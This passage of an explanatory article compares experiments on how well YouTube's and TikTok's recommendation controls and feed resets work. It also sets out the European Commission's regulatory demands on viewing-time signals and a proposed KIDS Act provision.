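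A 2022 study by Ricks and McCrosky of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, supports the survey participants' view. As Liu, Wu and Resnick describe it, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommendation. When someone pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, which the researchers had assigned at random. Of these buttons, "Don't recommend channel" led to recommendations that least resembled the rejected videos. In surveys and interviews, participants generally considered YouTube's controls ineffective and said that getting results took sustained effort.

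The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Videos from one channel tend to be very similar, so blocking the channel removes the closest matches to a rejected video. But it may leave dozens of other channels on the same topic, whose videos the bot experiment would still count. Mozilla's volunteers could also undo the button's effect by continuing to watch the kind of video they had rejected. Their results are better evidence of what happens in ordinary use, while the bot results show what a button can do when the viewer's behaviour doesn't counteract it.

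### Buttons and resets on TikTok

At the November briefing, officials said that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2026 experiment, however, marking cooking videos "Not Interested" after watching them cut their share of the feed by 84%, close to the 88% reduction on YouTube's homepage. The button also had more influence than viewing time in that test, the opposite of what the Commission alleges.

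Both claims about the button may be correct, because the experiment covered only 200 videos, which many people could watch in about an hour. The test accounts also marked every cooking video they were shown. Someone who rejects one diet video but watches the next five to the end gives TikTok conflicting signals, and it might then give more weight to viewing time. To test the Commission's claim, researchers would need to follow accounts for days after they last pressed the button, and have some accounts press it only occasionally.

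TikTok also lets people refresh their feed, which is supposed to give them a new start. Officials said this helps only briefly, but they gave no figures. As with the relapses in Kaplan and colleagues' study, a proper test would need to check whether the old topic returns to a refreshed feed faster than it appears in a new account's feed.

The nearest equivalent on YouTube is clearing the watch history. Chandio and colleagues' experiment showed that this changes the recommendations, but it did not show whether they become the same as a new account's.

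### What regulators want to change

The Commission wants TikTok to make its controls easier to find and use, rely more on what people explicitly say they want to see, and stop using viewing time to recommend videos. Dropping viewing time would be a fundamental change, because people press "like" on so few videos that TikTok would take much longer to identify their interests, including harmless ones.

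If platforms stopped using viewing time to choose recommendations, that might help people who linger on distressing videos without wanting more of them. But someone who likes dozens of weight-loss videos and follows their creators has expressed an explicit preference, and a feed that respected it could be just as repetitive as before. Preventing that would require limiting repetition even when the viewer has asked for more.

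Isola argues that the findings also have implications for all other very large platforms with similar feeds, since the DSA gives them the same duties. Officials told journalists that they were looking beyond TikTok, but declined to name other companies. The Commission has also objected to features that keep people watching whatever the topic. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), it criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender.

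In September 2026, the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act. According to Martin, it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The provision's effect would depend heavily on the word "solely", because YouTube already combines watch time with survey answers and so might be able to comply without making its recommendations less repetitive.
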